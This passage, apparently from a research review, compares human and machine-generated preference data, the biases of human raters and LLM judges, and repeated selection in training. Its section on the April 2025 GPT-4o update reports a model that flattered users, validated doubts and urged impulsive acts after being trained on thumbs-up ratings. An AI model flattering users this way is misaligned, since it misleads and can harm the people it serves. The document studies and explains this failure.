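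Banerjee and colleagues assumed a price of $1.30 per human pair. Synthetic pairs cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation. The models first learned to imitate the winning response in each pair, then trained on the pairs with DPO. For 2,048 test prompts, a separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's response with a reference response that people had preferred. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

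| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs (helpfulness / summarisation) | Better for helpfulness | Better for summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 / 5,200 | Synthetic, or level | Synthetic |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 / 20,600 | Synthetic, or level | Synthetic |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 / 51,500 | Synthetic, or level | Synthetic |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | None (compared with the best synthetic result above) | Human for two models, synthetic for one | Synthetic |

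Synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the win rate levelled off or fell, in one case from 88% to 79% on helpfulness. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that more pairs from the same small generator and the same judge add little new information. HelpSteer3 barely helped at $1,000 but was still improving the models at $13,000.

Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data mostly did worse than spending it all on the better one. For summaries by Llama-3.1, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Synthetic pairs outnumbered human ones even when 95% of the money went to human raters, and nobody chose which pairs the raters should judge.

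Human involvement didn't guarantee good data either. Training on the SHP dataset, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, made every model worse.

The experiment doesn't isolate the value of a human choice, because the human-rated and Qwen-rated summaries also came from different models. TL;DR's raters chose between summaries by language models from 2020 or earlier, while Qwen-3-32B chose between summaries by a much newer model. A model that imitates the winners may learn more from pairs of good summaries, even if the rater chooses carelessly, than from carefully judged pairs of poor ones. A cleaner test would have people and Qwen judge the same pairs.

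### How much the prices matter

The $1.30 figure covers only workers' pay and comes from another project, which paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 45,000 conversations. Banerjee and colleagues reached the same conclusions with prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but that range is narrow compared with the price gap between human and synthetic data. On helpfulness, 10,000 human pairs were roughly competitive with $200 to $400 worth of synthetic data, so people would have to work for about 2 to 4 cents a pair to match that price.

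On summarisation, synthetic data would have been the better choice at the quantities tested even if human labels were free. Qwen-2.5 won 41% of comparisons before training, fell to 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and needed about 6,000 to recover. With 12,000 pairs, which would cost $15,600, it reached 53%, well below its best result with synthetic data.

The synthetic price could fall much further. About 99% of it went to judging, mainly because Qwen-3-32B voted 32 times on every pair. On helpfulness, a single vote matched the majority 92% of the time on average, so one vote would have given mostly the same labels for about a twentieth of a cent per pair, including writing the text.

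### Who judges the result

One language model chose the winners in the synthetic data, and another graded the results. If the two models share biases that people don't have, the win rate will overstate the benefit of synthetic data.

To check the grader, gpt-oss-20b, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the grader 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the grader 78% and 66%. With 50 comparisons, each figure could easily be off by 12 percentage points, so this check could miss a moderate bias.

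The grader's instructions may also have affected the result. For summaries, they ranked brevity above coverage and accuracy and gave no weight to whether a summary read like a person's writing. Summaries averaged 92 tokens (words or parts of words) from models trained on synthetic data and 213 from models trained on human choices.

Machine labels can also do well when the test is agreement with human judgments. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used this test to compare hate-speech detectors trained on human labels with detectors trained on machine labels. Training on machine labels gave F1 scores 0.024 to 0.057 higher with three of the four language models used as starting points, and slightly lower with the fourth. The machine labels cost under $100, while the human labels cost $100 to $400. Testing against human judgments avoids having one language model grade another's influence,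 but the study concerns categories rather than preferences.

### How accurate must a selector be?

An inaccurate selector can still improve a dataset. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how accurate it must be when a generator gives each item a yes-or-no label. Suppose that a share p of the labels are wrong, and that the selector keeps a share φ of the right labels and ψ of the wrong ones. A simple classifier then trains on an unlimited number of the kept labels. It learns the correct rule if

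p < 1 / (1 + ψ / φ),

and the exact opposite of the rule if p is above this threshold. In plain terms, right labels must outnumber wrong ones after selection. That condition is (1 − p) × φ > p × ψ, which rearranges to the formula.

A rater who judges both correct and incorrect labels with 60% accuracy keeps 60% of the correct labels and 40% of the incorrect ones. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 0.4 / 0.6), or 60%. For a rater with 80% accuracy, it is 80%.

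Suppose 700 of a generator's 1,000 labels are wrong. The first rater keeps 180 correct labels and 280 wrong ones, so the classifier learns the wrong rule. The second keeps 240 correct labels and 140 wrong ones, so the classifier learns the right rule. If only 300 labels were wrong, the classifier would learn the right rule without any selection, because most labels would already be correct.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ, so a selector can be very useful even if it rejects most of the good data. One that accepts 10% of right labels and 1% of wrong ones has a threshold of 91%. Such a selector suits synthetic samples, which are easy to replace.

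The sharp switch between complete success and complete failure depends on unlimited data and on mistakes that are independent from one sample to the next. A rater who always misses the same kind of error would leave a pattern in the data that more samples can't correct.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a harder task, training a model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). The model's first choice was within 1% of the correct answer for 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close for 60% of matrices, but the model couldn't pick out the good ones. The candidate it rated most likely was that close for only 19% of matrices.

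A new model trained on 10 million unselected answers was less accurate than the generator, while one trained on perfectly selected answers was nearly twice as accurate as the generator. With imperfect selection, the new model overtook the generator at a threshold of about 65%. Feng and colleagues call this close to the generator's error rate, although they measured that rate at about 80% in an earlier test. The formula seems better at ranking selectors than at predicting exactly when one becomes good enough.

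A weaker model can be a better selector than a stronger one. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 and Llama 3 each select from news summaries written by Llama 2, keeping the ones to which the model assigned the highest probability. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but Llama 2's selection was more useful than Llama 3's, which was about as useful as a random one.

Later theory replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual trade-off. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a model that estimates numerical quantities and a selector with slightly mistaken beliefs about them. Selection removes random error but pulls the estimate towards those beliefs. The expected squared error is

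variance + bias².

Suppose an estimate has a variance of 4 and no bias. If selection cuts the variance to 1, it lowers the mean squared error as long as it adds a bias of less than √3, or about 1.7. A model trained on very little real data starts with more variance, so it can benefit even from a worse selector. When training repeats for many rounds, the selector's bias makes up a growing share of the error.

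Sheen and Zhou (2026) add in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that how strict the selection should be depends on how noisy the generator is and how wrong it was to begin with. The same selection rule can have different effects depending on whether the developer retrains the whole model or only part of it.

### How automatic judges err

A person and a language model can be right equally often but make different mistakes. One well-known difference is self-preference, in which a model rates its own output too highly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of their quality. Counting how often the judge prefers its own answers isn't enough, because those answers may really be better.

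*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) similarly compares how a judge ranks its own answers to medical questions with how outside judges rank them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to favour their own way of answering whether or not the answers are labelled.

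In *UDA* (2025), model judges' bias towards their own answers ranged from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models underrated themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in models that handle both images and text, and signs that Qwen models also favoured one another. A developer who uses the same family of models to generate and select samples may therefore reinforce that family's style instead of correcting its errors.

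Adding LLM judges helps less than adding people, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on questions about how two sentences relate, each of which many people had labelled. They measured the squared difference between the share of models and the share of people choosing each answer.

If people split 60/30/10 between three answers, one randomly chosen person's answer has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. Averaging three people's answers reduces this to 0.18, so a panel of models with an error of 0.18 is worth three people on this measure. On three tasks, a panel of 32 models was worth only 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Li and colleagues estimate that adding similar models indefinitely would raise these figures only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

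Panels work better when their judges make different errors. In small panels, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate but more distinctive ones slightly raised accuracy.

Language models' stated confidence is also a poor guide to when they might be wrong. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked a model to predict the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the descriptions contained no useful information, but 15 when they were detailed and its predictions were almost perfect.

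### Sending only some comparisons to people

A developer can let a model handle easy comparisons and pay people for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, did this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o chose a winner in every pair.
2. A reward model trained on these choices, and the researchers sorted the pairs by how strongly it agreed with GPT-4o.
3. They kept the choices with strong agreement, reversed those with very strong disagreement, and gave people some of the less clear-cut disagreements.
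4. They trained a new reward model on the trusted choices and the human ones, counting each human choice four times, and repeated the process.

On HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with chatbots, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when they labelled 7%. Xu and colleagues describe both results as equal to labelling everything by hand. Accuracy improved far less when people labelled randomly chosen pairs. At $1.30 a pair, human labels for all 161,000 HH-RLHF training pairs would cost about $209,000, and labels for 6% of them about $12,600.

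These savings are probably optimistic because Xu and colleagues reused existing labels instead of collecting new human choices. They first trained a reward model on all of the labels and reversed the ones it disagreed with (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). This made the "human" answers unusually easy for a reward model to learn, and it required the full set of labels that the method is meant to avoid. Real raters would make more mistakes, especially on the difficult pairs that this method sends them.

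Other methods set a limit on errors first. *HyPAC* (2026) starts with a sample that experts have labelled. It finds the highest level of model uncertainty at which errors stay within a chosen limit, accepts the model's answers below that level, and sends the remaining items to experts. *SCOPE* (2026) similarly accepts only as many pairwise judgments as a chosen error rate allows. If a model's uncertainty poorly predicts its errors, these methods can still keep errors low, but they save little money because they can accept very few of the model's answers.

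An uncertain comparison can also go to a stronger model before it goes to a human rater. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) guaranteed over 80% agreement with people while deciding almost 80% of comparisons. GPT-4 alone almost never reached that level of agreement on the same set.

More human labels help when a model is uncertain because it can't yet predict what people think, but not when it is uncertain because it predicts that they will disagree. Total uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to which comparisons need a person. Lail separated the two kinds of uncertainty and tested the method on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Sending raters the 10% of pairs with the most uncertainty of the first kind removed 83% more error than sending them the 10% with the most total uncertainty. However, sending the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked about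 as well and required no model.

People can also guide a model's choices instead of replacing them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people check a small set of comparisons and looked for more like the ones their reward model got wrong. Language models labelled these new comparisons after seeing related examples that people had judged. After eight rounds and about a million comparisons, the process continued without people and produced 26 million comparisons. The largest reward model trained on them beat all other open reward models on seven benchmarks.

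### Checkable answers, taste and expert knowledge

When a program can check an answer, paying a person to choose usually makes little sense. Nearly all correct programs and few incorrect ones pass good tests, which puts Feng and colleagues' threshold close to 100%. Skywork's annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run code.

If the aim is to produce images or poems that people like, people's choices define success, so a developer needs at least a sample of those choices to check whether an automatic judge is any good. Several people should judge each item in the sample. Human choices have their own biases, but agreement among models is no substitute for them on questions of taste.

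Expert knowledge falls in between, because a correct answer exists but few people can recognise it. In the bone-marrow study, automatic feedback helped much less than the pathologist's. Before relying on a cheaper judge, a developer can have an expert label a few hundred samples, then measure how many of the good and bad ones the judge accepts.

For instance, the pathologist judged 62% of the cell images implausible in the first round. A judge that accepted 90% of plausible images and 60% of implausible ones would have a threshold of 60%, so more than half of the images it kept would be implausible. If it accepted only 30% of the implausible ones, the threshold would rise to 75%, and about 65% of the kept images would be plausible.

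## What biases do raters bring in?

Asking more people to judge a sample reduces random mistakes, but it strengthens any bias most of them share. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and each rater has a 60% chance of picking the longer one. If a dataset builder asks 25 people and follows the majority, the longer answer wins about 85% of the time.

Raters are biased when they favour a trait that doesn't serve the dataset's purpose. Careful, honest people can do this without noticing, so bias differs from deliberate distortion.

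### The raters' backgrounds

People who volunteer to rate generated images are rarely typical of those who will later use the generator. The documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, which Taylor and colleagues quote, describes its raters as "largely WEIRD, or Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich, and Democratic". It adds that most were AI developers and enthusiasts, so their ratings would favor fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. The project didn't survey its raters, so this description is an informed guess. The LAION-Aesthetics scorer also learned from a third set of ratings, in which only 18 people rated images containing text.

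Paid annotators can be an unusual group too. Ma and colleagues report in their supplement that 56% of the people who judged images for HPDv3 were women and 89% were between 18 and 40. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Ma and colleagues consider this an advantage because such people know current fashions. That would suit a dataset for advertising clothes better than one meant to represent everyone.

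Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) object in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* that the project narrowed this group's taste further by filtering annotators and pairs. Someone who likes unconventional images could fail the entry test, and pairs that annotators disagreed on weren't used to train the reward model.

An unrepresentative group of raters biases a dataset only if its members choose differently from other people, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), people in several countries rated how well generated images matched their prompts. The average scores of the youngest and oldest raters differed by 0.07, while those of randomly formed groups differed by 0.01. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women and men differed in how harmful they rated generated images. Removing 350 sexual or gender-related images barely changed the gap, so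 it wasn't only a reaction to how the images showed women.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, 550 raters chose the better action in written scenarios, and raters of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. Most of the raters lived in the United States or Britain, however, so the study provides little evidence about wider cultural differences.

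The usual correction is to record raters' backgrounds, as *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) did for gender, age and ethnicity, and give more weight to groups with too few raters. This becomes unreliable when the imbalance is large. Suppose 89 of 100 raters are aged 18 to 40, but only half of the intended users are. Each of the other 11 raters must then count about eight times as much as each of the 89, so one careless person among the 11 can noticeably change the result. Recruiting a balanced group avoids this, although averaging groups with opposed tastes causes other problems.

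### Length, formatting and tone

Raters can see at a glance that an answer is long and neatly organised, but checking whether it is right takes work. Forecasting is a good test of how much this matters, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people rated the written reasoning behind forecasts. They mostly rewarded the right features, but gave length almost as much weight as any pattern of reasoning, even though length was only weakly related to accuracy.

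Raters' preference for longer answers can be dangerous in medicine. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the answers to clinical questions that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than the losers, and they also tended to score worse on the qualities that matter most for patient safety.

Evidence from chatbot arenas, where users compare two anonymous answers, is harder to interpret. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. But the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers, some of them incomplete, so users probably chose some of the longer answers because they were complete.

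Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tried to separate these effects using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They extended the Bradley–Terry model so that presentation could also affect the outcome:

log-odds that A wins = rating of A's model − rating of B's model + sum of (weight × difference in each feature).

The features included length, bold text, lists and vocabulary variety. Each chatbot has its own rating, so a feature doesn't get credit merely because good chatbots use it often.

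When the model included all the features, one standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning. For two otherwise equal answers, that means a 52.6% chance of winning instead of 50%. Varied vocabulary had a larger association, at 16.8%, but it may be a sign of better writing. Bold text mattered less when users had exchanged several messages with the chatbots before voting. But those users had chosen to keep talking, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

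Small advantages can still change a ranking. After the full adjustment, 36 of 116 chatbots moved by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, which used a lot of formatting, fell by 48. But the adjusted ranking matched outside tests of ability no better than the original did, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

There is less evidence about tone. *compar:IA* (2026), from the developers of the French arena, warns that users may favour confident answers over cautious ones with similar information, but does not measure this effect.

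Giving raters a detailed checklist can make their judgments worse. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. When practising lawyers compared two documents, their choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. When lawyers scored documents against expert-written checklists, the scores matched that order only 54.2% of the time, and the work took more than twice as long. The quality levels came from different instructions to the model, so the result depends on those instructions having worked. Still, a checklist can miss qualities that experts recognise but didn't think to list.

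### Correcting a bias during training

Developers can also leave the raters' choices alone and correct for a known bias when they train on them. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term to the DPO loss:

log-odds of picking A = r(A) − r(B) + θ × (trait of A − trait of B).

The trait is coded as 1 if a sample has it and 0 if not, and θ measures how strongly the rater favours it. If a sample wins partly because it has the trait, θ accounts for that part of the win, so the generator learns less from the choice. The generator learns more if a sample without the trait beats one that has it. If both samples have the trait or neither does, training proceeds as usual.

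Ferrara and colleagues tested the method with a bias of known size by signing chatbot answers with first names that suggested the writer's gender and race. Sixty simulated raters then chose between the answers, with an average bias of about 1 towards women's names and towards names that suggested a Black writer. The model signed with women's names about half the time before ordinary DPO and 96% of the time after it.

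A bias of 1 makes a rater choose the favoured name only 73% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. Training can exaggerate this preference because the optimal model multiplies the odds of a sample by exp(reward / β). With β = 0.3, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by 28, which raises a probability of 50% to 97%.

The correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift, depending on the model and trait. In the smaller of the two main models, the share of women's names ended at about 55%. Answer quality, as scored by a separate reward model, didn't fall.

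The correction worked less completely with real raters. Ferrara and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 annotators judged each pair of answers. Ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller model's average answer from 289 tokens to 385, and the correction reduced it to about 340. The right length isn't known, so a larger reduction wouldn't necessarily have been better.

An older method that penalises length directly removed more of the increase, but it overcorrected, biasing the model towards shorter answers. With the penalty at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, while the share with headings, lists or similar formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. Raters had liked both length and formatting, so suppressing one seems to have pushed the model towards the other. The new method has a similar weakness, because it corrects only the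 traits a developer specifies.

### Familiar text

People tend to like text that is easy to process and resembles what they have read before. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) calls this typicality bias and argues that it helps explain why chatbots repeat themselves. A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may give the same one each time.

They measured how typical a text was by the probability a language model gave it before any training on preferences. From an existing collection, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated as equally correct. The more typical answers tended to receive higher ratings for overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* describes this with the formula

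reward = true usefulness + α × log(original probability),

where α is zero if raters don't care how typical a text is. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, using two different language models to measure typicality.

Putting this reward into the RLHF problem gives

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β).

Suppose three coffee jokes are equally funny and the original model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.57, the most common joke's share rises to 59% if β = 1 and to 97% if β = 0.1. Raters' slight preference for the familiar is enough to cause this increase.

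The example shows how the mechanism works but not how large the effect is in practice. The study estimated α from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so α may partly reflect real differences in quality.

Raters probably aren't the only cause of repetition. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked chatbots to choose evenly among several options, and they gave the same option more than 94% of the time. The paper attributes this to training on instructions in general. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that found most of the loss of variety happened during DPO, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites another that found a major loss earlier, when developers train a model to imitate example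 answers.

These findings may not conflict, because *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage varies between model families. It also finds that some models produce more varied output than the data they should match. Typicality bias is therefore a plausible contributor but not a complete explanation.

The paper's remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no retraining. Instead of asking for one joke, for example, the user asks for five and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and raised human ratings by 25.7%. A dataset builder could use it to get more varied candidates, but raters might still pick the most familiar one.

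Instructions can warn raters about bias. For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six people judged which of two images better matched a prompt, and were told not to favour an image for being common, realistic or pretty unless the prompt required it. Most pairs of raters showed moderate to substantial agreement, so the task was workable, but there was no comparison group without the warning, so its effect is unknown.

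### Being agreed with

When people rate answers to their own questions, they may reward the ones that flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new reward probably amplified the model's sycophancy.

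The ratings may not have been the only cause of the flattery, because the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI published no figures for how much each change contributed.

Adding a reward based on user ratings can make training encourage flattery that the main reward discourages. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 1 but raises its reward from user ratings by 2. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training discourages it. If the main reward has only 60% of the weight, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, so training encourages it, although flattery's effect on each reward is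 the same.

OpenAI's tests before release had a similar weakness. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, as one would expect if people enjoy flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of users' positive responses.

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users liked the model. The company gave no results for these measures, but they address a clear weakness of tests that ask users what they like, which cannot detect a problem caused by training on those preferences.

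### Attractive images

Image-scoring models trained on human ratings can turn the raters' taste for certain kinds of picture into a general standard. When Krea released the image generator FLUX.1 Krea in 2025, it reported that the LAION-Aesthetics scorer strongly favoured women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Krea warned that using such a scorer to pick the best training images passes these biases on to the generator.

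The audit by Taylor and colleagues supports the claim about women. Among images scoring at least 6.5, captions mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 artworks from the website WikiArt. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored at least 6.5. Of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, 208 reached this score, compared with one of Pablo Picasso's 762.

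Newer reward models also have strong aesthetic biases. Guo and colleagues tested what happens when someone asks for an image most people would find unattractive. They took 300 ordinary image descriptions and had a language model add requests for features such as blur, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Image generators made one picture from each original and each altered description. For each pair, a reward model had to choose the picture that better matched the altered description.

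HPSv3 chose correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. BLIP, which matches images to captions and was not trained on human preferences, was right 96.5% of the time. The correct answers came from another AI model, which agreed closely with human judges.

Other reward models did much better, including PickScore, which was right 85% of the time. PickScore was trained on people's choices among images for their own prompts, while HPSv3 was trained partly on choices by paid annotators who were told not to judge by the prompt alone. This may explain part of the gap in accuracy, but the models also differ in other ways.

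Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with emotions. They edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 gave the angry version the higher score only 19% of the time. For fear and sadness, the figures were 32% and 44%.

They also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or other unconventional features. For each one, an image generator made a clean picture of the same subject. On a scale of roughly 0 to 15, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt asked for the unconventional style. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive generated images often score between 10 and 15.

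These tastes carry over to generators. DanceFlux is a version of the FLUX image generator trained further on an earlier HPS model and a measure of how well images match their prompts. When Guo and colleagues asked it for unattractive features, its picture matched the request better than an ordinary picture did only about 36% of the time. DanceFlux also drew happy faces reliably but often failed to draw angry ones.

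A replacement scorer can have its own biases. Ma and colleagues noticed that the open-source aesthetic model they had planned to use strongly favoured oil paintings, so they retrained it on 20,000 new annotations before selecting real images for their dataset. They do not report how much this helped.

Openly training for a specific taste seems to work better. FLUX.1 Krea, trained to suit Krea's own taste, followed requests for unattractive features better than any other FLUX model that Guo and colleagues tested. But it also started from an earlier version of FLUX with less preference training, so they couldn't tell which difference mattered. A developer can also score attractiveness separately from how well an image matches its prompt, and discard images that don't match before comparing the rest on looks.

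### How a preference for one trait shifts another

Raters who have no preference about a trait can still change how common it is. Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of women and men for the prompt "portrait of a doctor", but blurs the background in 60% of the portraits of women and only 20% of those of men. Raters ignore gender but like blurred backgrounds, so they give those images a weight of 3 and all others a weight of 1. Sampling by these weights raises the share of women from 50% to about 61%.

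| How the dataset is made | Women | Blurred backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | 40% |
| Rater picks from 2 | 55% | 52% |
| Rater picks from a very large pool | 61% | 67% |
| Keep only blurred backgrounds | 75% | 100% |

The raters did not prefer women, since 75% of the blurred portraits show women both before and after selection. Someone who saw only the overall share of women might conclude that they did. If a developer trains on the picks, the same process can repeat in the next generation.

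One correction is to compare women only with women and men only with men, then keep equal numbers of each. With pools of two, blurred backgrounds still rise to 50% of the dataset, but the share of women stays at 50%.

The example also helps explain part of the LAION-Aesthetics audit. Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5. None came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. But only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached that score, compared with 35 of 2,289 European paintings. As Taylor and colleagues note, the scorer rated flat pictures higher than objects, so some of the apparent bias between cultures may reflect what the museum collected from each.

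### Telling a bias from a taste

Whether a preference is a bias depends on what the dataset is for. A taste for blurred backgrounds is reasonable in portraits but would be a harmful bias in images for training a security camera. HPSv3 scores clean, cheerful pictures higher, which suits someone who wants attractive stock images but not an artist who asks for a frightening image. Guo and colleagues accept that such reward models do what their developers intended, but object to the aim.

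Votes alone can't show whether raters favour longer answers because they are better or because the raters are biased. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time. Length might add 1 to the reward because longer answers are better, or it might add nothing and the raters might have a bias of 1. Both explanations predict the same votes, and Ferrara and colleagues prove that this remains true however many people vote. Votes can show that one rater favours length more than another does, but not how much everyone should favour it.

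Outside evidence, where it exists, can help in assessing raters' preferences. Forecast outcomes showed that raters gave too much weight to length, and a test on real cells showed that the pathologist's preferences were useful for training. There is no equivalent test for whether a portrait should be bright.

In those cases, someone has to choose a target. Ferrara and colleagues' method keeps a trait as common as it was before preference training, unless the developer specifies another level. An equal split is easy to defend for the names in their experiment, but length has no obvious target. They suggest estimating the right level from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased, so the developer has to decide who those people are.

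## What happens when selection and retraining repeat?

After training a model on samples that people chose, a developer can use it to generate new samples, have people choose again, and train the next model on those choices. This loop can also form unplanned, when people post their favourite generated images online and developers collect them as training data. In both cases, people are choosing among samples from a model trained on earlier choices.

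### Model collapse

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models trained on the output of earlier models, and it can happen without any selection. Rare samples usually disappear first. Suppose one generated image in 1,000 shows a snow leopard. A dataset of 1,000 generated images then has a 37% chance of containing no snow leopards, and a model trained on a dataset without them is unlikely to draw one.

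*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) traces collapse to three kinds of error. The dataset is a limited sample, the model may be unable to represent everything in it, and training may not find the best version of the model.

Researchers use the term "model collapse" loosely. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict, and argues that the popular account oversimplifies the threat. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several of these definitions, including rapidly worsening performance, the loss of particular kinds of data, and "collapsing variance", in which the output becomes less varied. Collapsing variance is the closest to what repeated selection does.

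Selection narrows the data for a different reason. Even with unlimited samples and a model that learns them perfectly, a kind of image disappears if raters keep passing it over. The remaining images are the ones people like most, so repeated selection and retraining can look like steady improvement.

### Where the loop ends

Ferbach and colleagues analysed the case where every model trains only on chosen samples and the raters' taste never changes. The mean weight, the average of exp(r), rises towards the highest weight of any sample the first model could produce. The variance of the weights falls to zero, and only the samples with the highest reward remain.

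The proof uses the fact that each round raises the mean weight by at least an amount proportional to the variance of the weights. The mean can never exceed the highest weight, so the increases over all rounds have a finite total. The increases must therefore shrink towards zero, and so must the variance.

The table continues the example of plain, good and striking images, which have weights of 1, 2 and 4. The last column gives the share of striking images when raters choose from only two candidates.

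| Rounds | Plain | Good | Striking | Equivalent β in RLHF | Striking, pool of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | – | 20% |
| 1 | 26% | 32% | 42% | 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 10% | 24% | 65% | 1/2 | 38% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 82% | 1/3 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 95% | 1/5 | 69% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1/10 | 95% |

The share of striking images rises from 20% to 95% in five rounds with a very large pool, and in ten rounds with a pool of two. With the large pool, the variance rises from 1.29 to 1.61 in the first round, then drops to 0.19 by the fifth.

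One round of selection from a very large pool matches RLHF with β = 1. Each further round multiplies by exp(r) again, giving a factor of exp(t × r) after t rounds. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is the RLHF solution with β = 1/t. The equivalent penalty therefore weakens with every round, even if no one notices, whereas a developer using RLHF chooses β and can test the result.

Samples that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. If a quarter of the highest-reward images show night scenes at the start, a quarter of the surviving images do too. This assumes unlimited data. In a finite dataset, chance shifts the proportions a little each round and could eventually eliminate the night scenes, as in ordinary model collapse.

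Repeated selection and retraining can also make a rare good trait common. If a generator draws the right number of fingers in only 1% of its images, and a perfect rater chooses one image from each pool of four for retraining, the share rises to 4% after the first round, 15% after the second, 47% after the third and 92% after the fourth.

### Experiments with a classifier as the rater

Ferbach and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten equally common classes, such as planes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 to train the next version. A program simulated people's choices, using rewards from a classifier that correctly identifies about 92% of real test images.

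In the first experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane. The model ended up producing almost only planes, as the theory predicts.

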